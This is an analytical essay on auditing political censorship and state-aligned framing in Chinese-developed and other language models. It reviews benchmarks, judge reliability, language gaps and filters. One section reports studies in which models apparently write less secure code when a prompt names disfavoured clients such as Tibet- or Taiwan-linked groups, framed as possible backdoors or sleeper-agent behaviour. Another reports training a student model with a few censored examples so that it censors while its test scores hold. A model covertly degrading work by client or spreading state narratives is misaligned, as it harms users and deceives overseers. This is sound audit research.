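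Aleph Alpha, a German AI company, published a larger benchmark on September 28, 2026. It has 967 hand-picked questions on subjects that are sensitive in China. A grader sorts the answers into balanced accounts, statements of the party's position, evasions and refusals. According to Jarvis AI's *Čínské AI někdy odpoví propagandou, jindy raději odmítne* (2026), a Czech news report, six models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot gave balanced answers 17% to 41% of the time. DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about two thirds of the questions. On general questions unrelated to China, the same models gave mostly balanced answers.

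Two Western models, Mistral Small and Claude Sonnet 5, gave balanced answers to 92% and 70% of the questions, respectively. These scores are a better baseline than 100% for the best Chinese model, which scored 41%, 29 points below Claude. Some of that gap could come from the grader or from differences in what the models know. Aleph Alpha sells "sovereign" AI to governments and companies and gains if customers distrust its Chinese competitors, but it published its method and sample answers, so others can check them.

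SpeechMap, a public research project, tested the Qwen3 generation in May 2025. It found the open-weight versions broadly censored on topics critical of China, as *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) recounts. The commercial Qwen-Max also returned an unusual number of errors, which SpeechMap attributed to a further layer of censorship in the service. That explanation is plausible, but an overloaded server can also cause errors. Auditors can check for overload by sending harmless questions at the same time.

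CBS News' *Some topics are off limits inside popular Chinese-made free AI, researchers find* reported this kind of finding to a wide audience on October 2, 2026. According to the article, Qwen does not acknowledge the violent suppression of the 2019 protests in Hong Kong, has "no memory" of Tiananmen Square and is "programmed for censorship". The first claim is about Qwen's answers, so anyone can check it. Answers alone cannot establish the other two. A model may hold facts that it rarely gives, as Qwen3 does about Uyghurs.

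Results also vary between models from the same country. In *How pro-China are Chinese models?*, a study for the testing company Vals AI, Ozerov (2026) put hundreds of questions to Chinese and other models. The Chinese model GLM-5.3 Flash replied that China does violate human rights and listed the major documented areas.

### Why counting refusals misleads

Many audits lead with a count of refusals because it is easy to produce and almost objective. But a developer can lower the count by replacing refusals with official framing. Frank put 16 Chinese-language questions, all worded as accusations or provocations, to four models from Alibaba's Qwen family. An LLM judge scored the answers on his framing scale, from 1 (neutral) to 5, and refusals were left out of the average.

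| Model | Release | Refusals out of 16 | Average framing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | September 2024 | 1 | 4.33 |
| Qwen3-8B | April 2025 | 4 | 4.83 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | February 2026 | 0 | 5.00 |

Frank describes this as a fall in refusals from 25% to zero across three generations. The count rose from one to four and then fell to none, which is a small change in a small sample. The judge also tagged two of Qwen3.5-9B's sixteen replies, both short censorship scripts, as resembling refusals. The trend is therefore suggestive at best. Whether or not it is real, the last two rows show that an auditor who counted only refusals would have given both Qwen3.5 models a perfect result, although every answer the judge scored got the worst possible mark for framing.

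China Media Project (2026), a research group that studies Chinese media, similarly found that Qwen3 was "broadly aligned to give positive information on anything China-related". It links this to "information guidance", the Chinese state's practice of promoting preferred narratives as well as removing unwelcome ones.

The remedy is to record refusal and state-aligned framing separately. Yang and colleagues grade every answer once for each, and they don't count an apology followed by a real answer as a refusal. Their audit can therefore show when a model stops refusing and starts reframing, whereas a single "censorship rate" would combine the two.

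### Eight questions and thirty-two

Frank also screened 46 models from 28 developers, and the results show how misleading small question sets can be. He measured how much more often each model censored questions about China than matched questions about other countries. With eight questions of each kind, many models appeared to censor questions about China more often. The gap was 88 percentage points for Moonshot's Kimi K2, 75 for a version of DeepSeek V3, and 61 for a MiniMax model. With 32 questions of each kind, those gaps fell to 9, −3 and 0, while the gap for Baidu's ERNIE rose from −50 to 74.

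Of the 38 models with usable data in the larger screen, 29 had gaps within ten points of zero. Four had gaps above 20 points: ERNIE, Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Meituan, and Amazon's Nova.

Frank attributes the early results to noise, since with eight questions a single changed answer moves the rate by 12.5 points. Noise can't be the whole explanation, because a model whose true gap is nine points has almost no chance of showing an 88-point gap on eight questions drawn from the same pool. The first eight questions may have been more sensitive than the other 24, or the route to the model may have changed between the screens. Eight of the 46 models returned too many errors to use, so the connection was clearly a problem for some. If the first eight questions did cover the most sensitive topics, the larger screen also diluted an effect limited to those topics. Auditors should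 publish results for each topic beside the average.

### Errors by the grader

Frank tested the reliability of LLM judges by having a person and several models classify the same 96 answers, which came from models he had altered to weaken their censorship. The person classified 16% of the answers as evasive in the party's favour, compared with 32% for Claude Haiku and 45% for Gemini.

Gemini labeled 43 of the answers evasive, and the human rater agreed on 14. The rater considered about half of the other 29 partly factual and most of the rest either generic filler or accurate. Gemini evidently mislabeled incomplete answers as politically evasive.

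These counts allow a rough estimate of how such a judge distorts a published rate. The person marked about 15 answers as evasive, and Gemini flagged 14 of them (93%). It also flagged 29 of the other 81 (36%). Suppose a judge with these error rates grades 100 answers from a model that evades 10 times. It would flag 9 of the 10 evasive answers and 32 of the other 90, so the auditor would publish a rate of about 42%. For a model that evades 50 times in 100, the published rate would be about 65%. Both published rates are too high, especially the first, and the fivefold difference between the models shrinks to about 1.5-fold.

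An auditor who has checked a sample by hand can undo this:

true rate = (published rate − f) / (s − f)

where s is the share of evasive answers that the judge catches and f is the share of other answers that it wrongly flags. With the figures above, (0.42 − 0.36) / (0.93 − 0.36) gives back roughly 10%. The values of s and f have to come from the audit's own answers. They vary by topic: Frank's judges nearly always agreed about Tiananmen and often split over Uyghurs. The formula also takes the human rater as the truth, and when two people graded a different set of Chinese-language answers for him, they agreed only modestly on which were evasive.

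Some published results limit how often their own judge can have wrongly flagged an answer. Mistral Small scored 92% in Aleph Alpha's benchmark, so the grader can have wrongly faulted at most 8% of the model's answers. In October 2026 Interpretic AI, a company that publishes modified models, put Pan and Xu's questions to Qwen3.8-27B in Chinese. Its judge found censorship in 98 of 113 answers to sensitive questions from the original model, and in 4 of 113 from a version with the censorship removed. A judge that wrongly flagged a third of candid answers could not have passed 109 from the modified model. The judge might still be too lenient, and Interpretic doesn't say which model did the grading or whether anyone checked it. Interpretic also has a product to promote, and *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no independent replication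 by November 1.

Frank's framing scores for Qwen come from a single Gemini judge, and nobody has checked the perfect scores of five against human ratings. He asks readers to treat the framing scores as a ranking.

### Whose questions?

The most serious objection to all these studies is that a list of questions reflects the politics of whoever wrote it, and wording alone can be enough to do this. One of Pan and Xu's questions asks about the "1989 Tiananmen Square protests and massacre" in English and the "June Fourth Incident" in Chinese. Another asks about "Taiwan" in English and the "Republic of China" in Chinese. The list also calls Ai Weiwei a "pro-democracy activist", and Pan and Xu accept that calling him an artist might have produced different answers.

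The choice of subject matters at least as much. CAISI's score counts only the Chinese Communist Party's talking points, so it would not change if an American model repeated American ones. CAISI is also part of a government with a stake in the result. In the announcement, the Commerce Secretary took the evaluation as proof that "American AI dominates".

Lists of questions about China can also miss part of what Chinese models do. CEIAS, a Central European institute that studies Asia, points out that most tests of these models cover only Tiananmen, Xinjiang and similar subjects. When Aleph Alpha asked Qwen 3.6 about censorship in the United States, the model began with a fairly balanced description and ended by defending China's way of governing the internet.

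The best reply to the objection is to match each question about China with one of the same form about another country. Frank pairs the Tiananmen killings with the 1970 shootings at Kent State University, the camps in Xinjiang with the American internment of people of Japanese descent, and Tibet with Western Sahara. If a model's answers about China reflect only a general caution about state violence, its answers about the other countries should be cautious too. All nine open-weight models in his framing test, including the Qwen models, scored close to 1 on the questions about other countries. A model that gives neutral answers about Kent State but denies established facts about Tiananmen is applying a double standard, whatever one thinks of Frank's choice of subjects.

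He also wrote each question at four levels of hostility. The Chinese models that refused to answer questions about Tiananmen did so even when he asked plainly what had happened there. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused only provocative wordings, such as those calling Xi a dictator, so its refusals look more like ordinary caution.

*Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) applies the same idea on a larger scale, with 100 questions on subjects sensitive in China and 100 on subjects sensitive in the United States. On the China questions, DeepSeek-R1 departed from the reference models in every category, while a copy hosted by Amazon did not. According to the paper, the reference models are mostly Western, and using others could change the result. Matched questions make this problem visible, because an unusual choice of reference models should affect both sets, but they don't remove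 it.

*InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests whether models will help with propaganda campaigns, uses a different kind of control. It compares how often a model complies with harmless political requests and with requests to write claims critical of China that mainstream Western media have reported. In ten of 19 models, compliance was less than ten points lower for the China requests. Claude Opus 5 complied with 83% of the China requests and 70% of the harmless ones. Without the harmless requests, a Chinese model that refused because of censorship would have looked good at resisting propaganda.

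No pair matches perfectly. Kent State left four people dead, and the United States has formally apologised for the internment, so an American model has little official denial to repeat about either event. A stricter control would use events that a Western government still disputes. A gap between the two halves of a pair also doesn't show what caused it. In Frank's larger screen, Amazon's Nova censored questions about China 38 points more often than their counterparts, even though no Chinese regulator approves its answers. Frank suspects that its training data is the cause.

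## Changing the language or the stated context of a question

When an auditor compares one model with others, the result depends on which others the auditor chose. Comparing a model with itself reduces that dependence. The auditor keeps the question the same and changes one thing around it, such as the language or a phrase stating which country the model is working in or who its client is. The auditor then compares the answers. Because the model and the subject stay the same, a consistent difference in the answers has to come from the change.

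The auditor also doesn't need to know the correct answers to use this method. If a model gives incompatible accounts of an event in Chinese and English, at least one is wrong, even if the auditor can't tell which.

It is hard to change only one thing about a question. Translating it also changes which part of the training text most influences the answer, and provides a clue about the reader. A difference between a model's answers in two languages can therefore come from the developer, from the training text, or from the model adapting its answer to the likely reader.

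### Chinese against English

When CAISI tested Kimi K2 Thinking, the model agreed with far more of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points in Chinese than in English, and with very few in Spanish or Arabic. Its Chinese score was similar to that of DeepSeek's R1-0528, the most censored Chinese model CAISI had tested. Anyone who tested Kimi only in English would have missed most of its agreement with the talking points.

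*Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* reports that SpeechMap's tests of Qwen3 gave a similar order, with censorship most thorough in Chinese, still present in English and patchy in Finnish. Pan and Xu found that all the models they tested, including the American ones, refused more often in Chinese than in English, though the gap between languages was smaller than the gap between Chinese and American models.

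Ozerov asked his questions in English, Russian, Spanish, Simplified Chinese (used in mainland China) and Traditional Chinese (used mainly in Hong Kong and Taiwan). He scored each answer from −1 (least favourable to China) to +1 (most favourable). Most models, both American and Chinese, gave more favourable answers in Simplified Chinese than in English, Russian or Spanish, but the differences were much larger in the Chinese models.

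Answers were also slightly more favourable in Simplified than in Traditional Chinese. Bad translation can hardly explain this, because the wording barely changes. But the difference could still come from the training text, since most text in Simplified characters comes from mainland China and much of the text in Traditional characters comes from elsewhere.

The Taiwan benchmark, *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, found the opposite pattern in some Chinese models. Its author, Ju-Chun Ko, is a member of Taiwan's legislature. Ko put ten questions, such as "Is Taiwan a country?", to 17 models in English and Traditional Chinese. An answer passed only if it acknowledged Taiwan's sovereignty and self-government and contained no evasion or Communist Party slogan. The scores therefore measure agreement with one side of a dispute, but the difference between languages is still informative. Ten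 of the models scored as follows:

| Model | Passed in Chinese (of 10) | Passed in English (of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 10 | 8 |
| MiniMax M2 | 5 | 6 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 3 | 2 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0 | 0 |

Ko suggests that DeepSeek Chat, Qwen 2.5 and Kimi scored lower in English because they were deliberately tuned to spread Beijing's account among English speakers, but calls the idea speculative. The differences are too small to support it. Qwen's and Kimi's scores each differ by a single answer. DeepSeek Chat passed four questions in Chinese that it failed in English, and passed none in English that it failed in Chinese. Ko calculates a probability of 0.046 for this result, just under the usual threshold of 0.05, but uses an approximation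 that is unreliable with only four cases. If language made no difference, each of the four questions would be equally likely to favor either language, and the probability of all four favoring the same one would be 0.125.

Using Traditional characters may also have improved the Chinese scores. A question in Traditional characters probably comes from someone in Taiwan or Hong Kong, and a model could adjust its answer for that reader. Ko did not test Simplified Chinese. The paper's headline count of 15 out of 17 models with inconsistent results between languages is too high, because its table shows identical results in both languages for five of them.

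### State media in the training text

Models from OpenAI and Anthropic are more favorable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English, though neither company has an obvious reason to make them so. In six linked studies published in *Nature* in 2026, Waight and colleagues trace this difference to the training text. Their explanation is the main alternative to insertion as a cause of language gaps.

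The first study produced the 1.64% match rate for the Chinese part of the CulturaX collection. Waight and colleagues gathered 530,694 newspaper articles that followed government scripts and 198,872 articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought, and searched the collection for pages that shared many five-word sequences with them. The match rate is about 41 times the share of pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia. The rate was about 3% to 24% among pages that mention political leaders or institutions. Only 12% of the matching pages came from known government or news sites, so excluding official sites would remove little of this text.

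OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training data, so Waight and colleagues looked for traces of it in the models' output. They took 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state-directed articles and gave each model the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from the rest of CulturaX. A model is unlikely to do this with text that wasn't in its training data.

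Waight and colleagues then tested how such text affects a model. They chose the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, because its training data contained very little Chinese. They trained each copy of the model on one of three sets of Chinese documents: government-scripted news, other state-controlled news on the same topics and dates, or ordinary web pages. They then used the same English examples to train every copy to answer questions. GPT-4o judged whether each copy's answers to 144 questions about China were more favourable to the government than those of a model trained without the extra Chinese text.

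After retraining on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer almost 80% of the time when asked in Chinese. The other two sets also made its answers more favourable to the government, but less so. After 64,000 documents, the copy trained on scripted news answered "Is China an autocracy?" by calling China a democratic country, while the copy trained on web pages still called it an autocracy.

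The post-training in this experiment was ordinary, in English, and did not teach the model how to answer questions about China. The slant came entirely from the bulk text. It was strongest in Chinese, weaker in Japanese and Korean, and also present in English. Auditors find the same pattern in released models.

The experiment probably exaggerates the effect of each article, because Llama was trained on the Chinese documents last, and text from late in training tends to affect a model more. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but they present it as showing a plausible mechanism and say they don't know how closely it resembles commercial training.

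They then checked whether commercial models had the predicted gap. Nine research assistants compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one to a Chinese question and one to its English equivalent. Both answers were translated into the same language so that the assistants could not tell which was which. They judged the answer to the Chinese question more favourable 75.3% of the time when the subject was China and 52.8% of the time, close to chance, when it was not. With an LLM judge, the figures for questions about China were 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 72.6% for GPT-3.5, well below those already given for the larger Claude Opus and GPT-4o. Questions that real users had put to ChatGPT or posted on two Chinese question-and-answer sites produced the same gap.

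The last study covered 37 other countries. In each, at least 70% of the world's speakers of the national language live in the country, so one government's media can dominate the text in that language. Waight and colleagues asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in the local language and in English. The less free a country's press, the more the local-language answers favoured its government compared with the English ones. For countries with a free press, there was little difference, or the English answers were slightly more favourable. Insertion is a poor explanation for this pattern, since Anthropic, for example, is unlikely to have tuned Claude to favour the government of Turkmenistan, one of the 37.

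The result is a correlation, and countries with an unfree press differ from others in many ways. The pattern could arise because people write more warmly about everything in some languages. Waight and colleagues tested this by asking about the United States and China in the same 37 languages, and did not find the pattern. The effect of state media is harder to separate from that of sincere patriotism among ordinary writers, but an auditor has little need to separate them because a model inherits the slant from either source.

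The commercial audits used models from 2023 and 2024, but the same researchers have since repeated the main ones on current models. Messing, a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and pro-government answers across 38 countries, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. Every current model they tested still favoured Chinese leaders and institutions more in Chinese than in English. The newer models also completed phrases from state media much more often than the older ones did.

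DeepSeek's models fit this account less well. In the original paper, DeepSeek-R1 was more favourable to China than GPT-4o on 99% of the questions, in English as well as Chinese. For the rerun, an LLM judge compared the answers of nine current models in pairs, and the team ranked the models with the Bradley–Terry formula, a standard way to turn the results of paired contests into a ranking:

P(i beats j) = sᵢ / (sᵢ + sⱼ)

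Here s is a model's strength, meaning how favourable it is to China, and the calculation finds the strengths that best fit all the results. DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable in both languages, and its English answers included official phrases such as "whole-process people's democracy". The Chinese state controls far less of the world's English text than of its Chinese text, so if the model had only inherited its bias from training text, we would expect a milder result in English. But a company that trains on an unusually large share of Chinese text could produce some of this bias in English unintentionally, since Llama's English answers also shifted.

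### Subtracting the American gap

If American models also lean towards Beijing in Chinese, a language gap in a Chinese model can't prove insertion. An auditor can try to subtract the part of the gap that any model would have. Economists call this method difference-in-differences:

D = (C_zh − C_en) − (A_zh − A_en)

C is the Chinese model's score in Chinese (zh) or English (en), and A is the American model's. CAISI's scores for Kimi were 26% and 7%. Suppose that an American model agreed with 8% of the same talking points in Chinese and 2% in English; these two numbers are invented for the example. Then

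D = (26 − 7) − (8 − 2) = 19 − 6 = 13 points

On this reading, six of Kimi's 19 points come from inherited bias and the other 13 come from something specific to Kimi. Ozerov found that Chinese models have much larger language gaps, which suggests that D would usually be positive with real scores too.

However, the 13 points would measure the effect of Moonshot's decisions about political answers only if Kimi would otherwise have had the same gap as the American model, which is unlikely. A company with customers in China has good commercial reasons to train on more Chinese text, and so takes in more state media. Chinese rules also require developers to remove "illegal" content from the training data, which skews what remains. This filtering is deliberate, but it differs from teaching a model a false answer, and D does not separate the two.

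The American model is not a neutral baseline either. Its developer may have trained it to answer similarly in every language, which would shrink its gap and inflate D. Waight and colleagues point out that a company could remove the gap entirely by translating questions out of users' view. The gap also varies between models from the same company, as it did between Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus, so the auditor's choice of American model can change D.

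Which model appears more sensitive to language also depends on whether the gap is measured in percentage points or as a ratio. In percentage points, Kimi's gap in the example is three times as large as the American model's. By ratio, the American model is more sensitive, because it agreed with four times as many talking points in Chinese as in English, while Kimi agreed with 3.7 times as many.

The method can also miss censorship that is equally strong in both languages. DeepSeek R1 failed all ten of Ko's questions in both languages, so its language gap is zero. Claude Opus 4.5 failed two in Chinese and none in English. If the score is the number of failures, D = (10 − 10) − (2 − 0) = −2, which makes R1 look better than Claude. An auditor therefore has to report the scores in each language as well as the gap.

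A model can learn to praise the government from newspapers in its training text, but it can't learn from them to decline to discuss Tiananmen. Refusals have to come from post-training or a filter. A high refusal rate that appears only in Chinese is therefore better evidence of a developer's choice than a warmer tone is, although the small rise in American models' refusals shows that general caution can vary with language too. To separate the developer's choices from the effect of the training text, an auditor needs to hold that text fixed, for example by comparing versions of one model before and after post-training.

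### The stated country and the form of the answer

Ozerov suspected that models use the language of a question to infer whose perspective to take. To test this, he kept the language fixed and added a system prompt saying that the model was working inside a company in the United States, mainland China, Russia, Taiwan or an unspecified place. Some models favoured China more when the prompt placed them in mainland China rather than the United States. Telling models they were in the United States generally reduced their lean towards China.

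This comparison avoids the main weakness of the language tests, because the model draws on text in the same language each time. It suggests that some models adjust their political answers to the apparent audience. A developer could have trained a model to follow Chinese rules only for Chinese users, but the model could equally have learned from ordinary text that people at companies in China write more carefully about the government.

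The results also changed, sometimes substantially, when Ozerov required a structured yes or no, and the models reasoned much more often about which answer the questioner expected. An audit built on yes-or-no questions may therefore measure how models behave in tests. The difference between the two scripts was also much larger in a multiple-choice version than in free answers.

Ozerov also ran Chinese models inside two agent harnesses, programs that let a model do coding work with tools. The models typically refused less often, gave fewer official positions and showed a weaker overall lean. A harness surrounds the question with technical instructions, which may make the exchange unlike the conversations in which the model learned its political answers. Results from a chat window may therefore overstate how much of this behavior a programmer using the same model would see.

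Political framing can also appear in routine tasks that don't seem political. Some models, including OpenAI's newest image model, inserted official Chinese terms implying that Taiwan is part of China. Ko offers a mundane explanation for such wording. The international standard for country codes lists Taiwan as a "Province of China", and airlines, hotels and shops copy the list onto their websites. Nobody has measured how much of this text ends up in training data.

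### Code for different clients

The same design works when the task has nothing to do with politics. For *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), the American security company CrowdStrike gave DeepSeek-R1 50 programming tasks and changed only the phrase in the system prompt that named the client, such as "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". It ran each task five times with each of 121 versions of the prompt, including one that named no client, for a total of 30,250 requests. An LLM judge scored the security of the code. A person checked 85 of the replies and found that the judge had identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy.

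Without a named client, 19% of the code was vulnerable, compared with 27.2% for an industrial control system based in Tibet. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50%, or about eight percentage points in absolute terms.

Lawfare, an American publication on national security law, carried the objection that CrowdStrike may have picked its most striking scenario. The objection has merit because the published figure is only slightly above what chance could produce. With 250 replies per prompt version, treated as independent, the worst of the 120 client phrases would come out at roughly 25% by chance even if none of them had any effect. However, CrowdStrike says that mentions of Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans, made the code significantly less secure. The rates for all 121 versions would show how general the effect is.

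CrowdStrike's finding on refusals is firmer. DeepSeek-R1 declined 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. In some of its refusals, R1 planned the program in detail in its reasoning, then declined in a one-line reply. CrowdStrike ran the downloaded weights without an external filter, so the refusals came from the model itself.

CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained its model to write insecure code. It suggests that the insecure code is an unintended result of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour also makes it behave badly elsewhere. Training the model to follow the Chinese Communist Party's positions may have taught it to associate Uyghurs or Falun Gong with bad things, which could lead it to write worse code when a prompt mentions them. CrowdStrike did not test this explanation.

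Booz Allen (2026), an American consultancy that works for the US government, ran a similar test on Qwen3-Coder, three other Chinese models and Claude Opus 4.6, with more than 2,800 trials. Its technical appendix describes 27 combinations of client and country, with the user's task identical each time. Three of the four Chinese models wrote more vulnerable code for the US government, with the largest increase, 130%, in Qwen3-Coder, according to *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026). This relative increase means little without the starting rate.

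Luria's own subject is a stricter test by his company, Hirundo. It ran a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder on its own machines and had it build the same web service again and again, in which users sign up, log in and store a private secret. Only the client in the system prompt changed. Hirundo then attacked the finished programs with ready-made exploits from BaxBench, a public benchmark. SecurityLab (2026), a Russian security news site, gives the absolute rates behind the three gaps that Luria reports:

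| Clients compared | What Hirundo counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| US and Chinese defence contractors | Programs that at least one attack broke into | 70% and 59% |
| Hong Kong democracy group and neutral client | Programs that let any user read others' secrets | 47% and 37% |
| US defence contractor and neutral client, with an instruction to write secure code | Programs that at least one attack broke into | 74% and 59% |

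Working attacks are better evidence than an LLM judge's opinion of the code or an automatic scan. Hirundo ran a common code scanner on 1,840 of the programs and it flagged two, while the attacks succeeded against 1,144.

The choice of task is a serious weakness. Hirundo tried 11 tasks in a small sample and built the study on the one with the clearest gap. With 190 programs for each contractor, a gap as large as the one between the two would arise by chance about once in 40 tries. Across 11 tasks, at least one would show such a gap nearly a quarter of the time even if the client never mattered. If Hirundo generated all of these programs afresh after choosing the task, the finding holds for that task but is not evidence about the other ten. The three reported gaps also use different pairs of clients and different measures, out of many possible combinations.

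The comparison between the two defence contractors is the best designed, because only the country differs. But Hirundo tested no American model, so there is no American gap to compare with this one. The company also sells fixes for the problem it reports. Hirundo concedes in the appendix that the study cannot show whether anyone put the gap there on purpose. That is much more cautious than Luria's talk of "backdoors" and a "sleeper agent" (a model that behaves normally until a trigger appears).

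An 11-point gap would be clumsy sabotage. Uren (2026) points out in *Chinese AI Can Learn to Love the West* that more than half of the programs failed even for the Chinese contractor, so anyone using them would need other checks. A saboteur might accept a small effect to avoid detection, but carelessness that varies with the prompt would look the same. SecurityLab reported on October 29 that an independent check had cast doubt on Hirundo's conclusions, while *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* had found no third-party replication by November 1. Hirundo says the gaps closed in a copy of the model from which it had removed the political alignment. That would place the cause in the weights but would not show that Alibaba intended the gaps.

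## Comparing a model's service, its downloadable weights and its derivatives

Hirundo compared Qwen3-Coder with an edited copy to argue that the fault lay in the model's weights. Auditors can also locate censorship by comparing versions of a model, and they can usually start with two that the company provides, the chatbot on its website and the weights it publishes.

The auditor asks the service and the downloaded weights the same question. If the service blocks the question and the weights answer it, the cause is something only the service has, usually a filter but possibly a system prompt or a skewed search tool. If neither answers, the cause is in the weights. The service may have a filter as well, but this comparison can't detect it.

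The comparison works only if the service runs the same version of the model as the downloadable weights, which outsiders often can't confirm. Testing the weights through another company's servers adds a second problem, because that company's setup can change the answers. This probably happened with Amazon's copy of DeepSeek-R1, which gave Western-style answers about China even though tests of the weights found censorship. Amazon's answers alone would wrongly suggest that R1's censorship is all in DeepSeek's own service.

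### Catching a filter at work

ChinaTalk published an early comparison, Yu's *Censorship's Impact on China's Chatbots*, in 2024. Yu put political questions to Chinese models on Hugging Face, where developers post open weights, and to the versions the same companies offered in China. In Chinese, Baichuan's model on Hugging Face answered that political interference could affect the courts, while the version on the company's website answered that Chinese courts work without interference. DeepSeek's answers followed the party line in both places.

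Such differences are more likely to come from a different version of the model or a system prompt than from keyword filters, which Yu suggests as a possible cause. A keyword filter removes text and can't compose a paragraph about independent courts. Baichuan and Alibaba's Qianwen also sometimes reversed their answers when Yu asked again, so one answer from each place is weak evidence.

In *Characterizing the Implementation of Censorship Policies in Chinese LLM Services*, Ablove, Chandrashekaran and colleagues (2026) observed filters without needing the weights. In March 2025 they typed 80 questions into five Chinese chat services, in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, and recorded the data passing between each company's server and the browser. When they asked Qwen's service who leads China, the server sent an answer naming Xi Jinping, but the page showed only a warning about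 inappropriate content, because a filter had removed the answer after the model produced it.

The services blocked questions at up to three points: when the question arrived, around the web search, and while sending the answer to the user. DeepSeek's page shows a blocked question as if the model had refused it, but the server's data contain the label "content_filter".

Baidu's service blocked 74% of the English questions at least once in five attempts, Kimi 46%, DeepSeek 35%, Qwen 20% and ByteDance's Doubao 4%. The rates in Simplified Chinese were two to ten percentage points higher. Experts on Chinese censorship helped choose the questions, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. They also exclude anything the model itself withheld, so Doubao's 4% doesn't show that its answers were candid.

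Four of the services blocked the same questions on arrival every time. Output filters, which block answers, were much less consistent. Only about one in twelve of the questions they ever blocked was blocked in all five attempts. An auditor who asks each question only once can therefore easily miss an output filter and conclude that the service and the weights behave alike.

### DeepSeek-R1 on and off DeepSeek's servers

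Naseh, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025), in *R1dacted*, showed that R1 also censors when run from its downloadable weights. They gathered questions from Reddit, Twitter and GPT-4o on subjects that Chinese censors had removed from the internet. They discarded any question that one of three American models flagged as unsafe, and kept 10,030 English questions that R1 censored. The safety check was necessary because many prompts in an existing set on sensitive Chinese topics asked for something harmful, and one of OpenAI's models had censored about 83% of that set as a result.

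R1 normally writes out its reasoning before it answers, but it skipped this step on the 10,030 questions. It gave a stock answer favourable to China to 97.3% of them and refused to answer the other 2.7%. When asked about the history of Taiwan's independence movement, for example, it replied that Taiwan had belonged to China since ancient times.

The set contains only questions that R1 censored, so it can't be used to measure how often R1 censors. To measure that, Naseh and colleagues wrote 30 new questions on each of 96 sensitive subjects. For 66 of the subjects, R1 censored all 30 questions. It showed no censorship when they asked it to translate or summarise articles on the same kinds of subject, so an audit made up of such tasks would have missed the censorship.

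Alibaba's QwQ-32B, by contrast, clearly refused only 13 of the 10,030 questions when run locally, and most of those 13 were about Tiananmen. Alibaba's website was much stricter with the same model, so most of the hard censorship is in the service. However, Naseh and colleagues don't give a figure for the website, and the 13 refusals don't include answers that merely repeated the official line.

Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025), in *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, compared R1's reasoning with its final answers. They took 646 topics from an archive of articles censored in China and asked R1, in Chinese and through DeepSeek's API, to comment on each as a social issue. Twelve requests (1.9%) produced neither reasoning nor an answer. The API returned the error "Content Exists Risk" for four of these and a blank for the other eight.

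For the rest, they counted how many of the topic's words appeared in the reasoning and how many in the answer:

relevance = (topic words in the answer / topic words in the reasoning) × 100

In 72 cases (11.1%), the score was zero, meaning the reasoning mentioned the topic but the answer contained none of its words. Qiu and colleagues count these as suppression. Suppression rates were highest for law enforcement, politics and history.

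The measure is crude because it gives zero to an answer that paraphrases the topic and a good score to one that repeats the topic's name and then gives the government's account. None of the 20 comparison topics, such as the Suez Canal blockage, scored zero. But if the true rate of zero scores were 11%, a sample of 20 would still contain none about one time in ten.

A second test in the paper is weaker. Qiu and colleagues gave R1's reasoning to another DeepSeek model, V3, and treated V3's reply as the answer R1 should have given. When words such as "government" and "transparency" appeared in V3's replies but not in R1's, they interpreted the difference as suppression. But "evaluation", "dimension" and "objective" were missing from R1's answers even more often. Those words are typical of comments on a draft, so V3 may have been reviewing the text it received.

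Naseh and colleagues found censorship on nearly every question, while Qiu and colleagues found it in about 13% of cases, although both studies drew on the same archive of censored articles. The rates probably differ because the studies counted different things as censorship. Naseh's team counted patriotic stock answers even when they named the topic, but such answers pass Qiu's keyword test. Qiu and colleagues suggest instead that Naseh's team tested distilled models with stricter moderation. This misreads Naseh's results, in which the high rates came from the full R1 and the distilled models censored almost nothing.

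R1 wrote out its reasoning for all but 12 of Qiu's topics, whereas it skipped it on the questions in Naseh's set. This may be because a request to "comment on this social issue" triggers the trained response less reliably than a direct question does.

Because Qiu and colleagues used only the API, they can't say where the 72 off-topic answers came from. The error messages came from DeepSeek's server. The off-topic answers probably came from the model, since the filters that Ablove and colleagues observed delete text or replace it with a stock notice. Running the same 646 prompts on the downloaded weights would help settle the question.

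### Whether distilled models inherit censorship

Naseh and colleagues found almost no censorship in the six distilled versions of R1 that DeepSeek released, four based on Qwen and two on Llama. Each censored at most 0.30% of the questions that R1 had censored. This contrasts with a finding cited in *Bilingual Bias* that R1's distilled models inherit its censorship.

The same team then showed that a student model can learn censorship from its training data. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 reasoning examples and added a few of R1's censored answers about Taiwan. With 30 of these answers, the student censored 191 of 200 other questions about Taiwan. With ten, it censored 82%, or 98.5% if all ten were the same stock refusal. The student also began to censor other topics related to China. Its scores on mathematics and science tests hardly changed, so a company that checked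 only those scores wouldn't have noticed the censorship.

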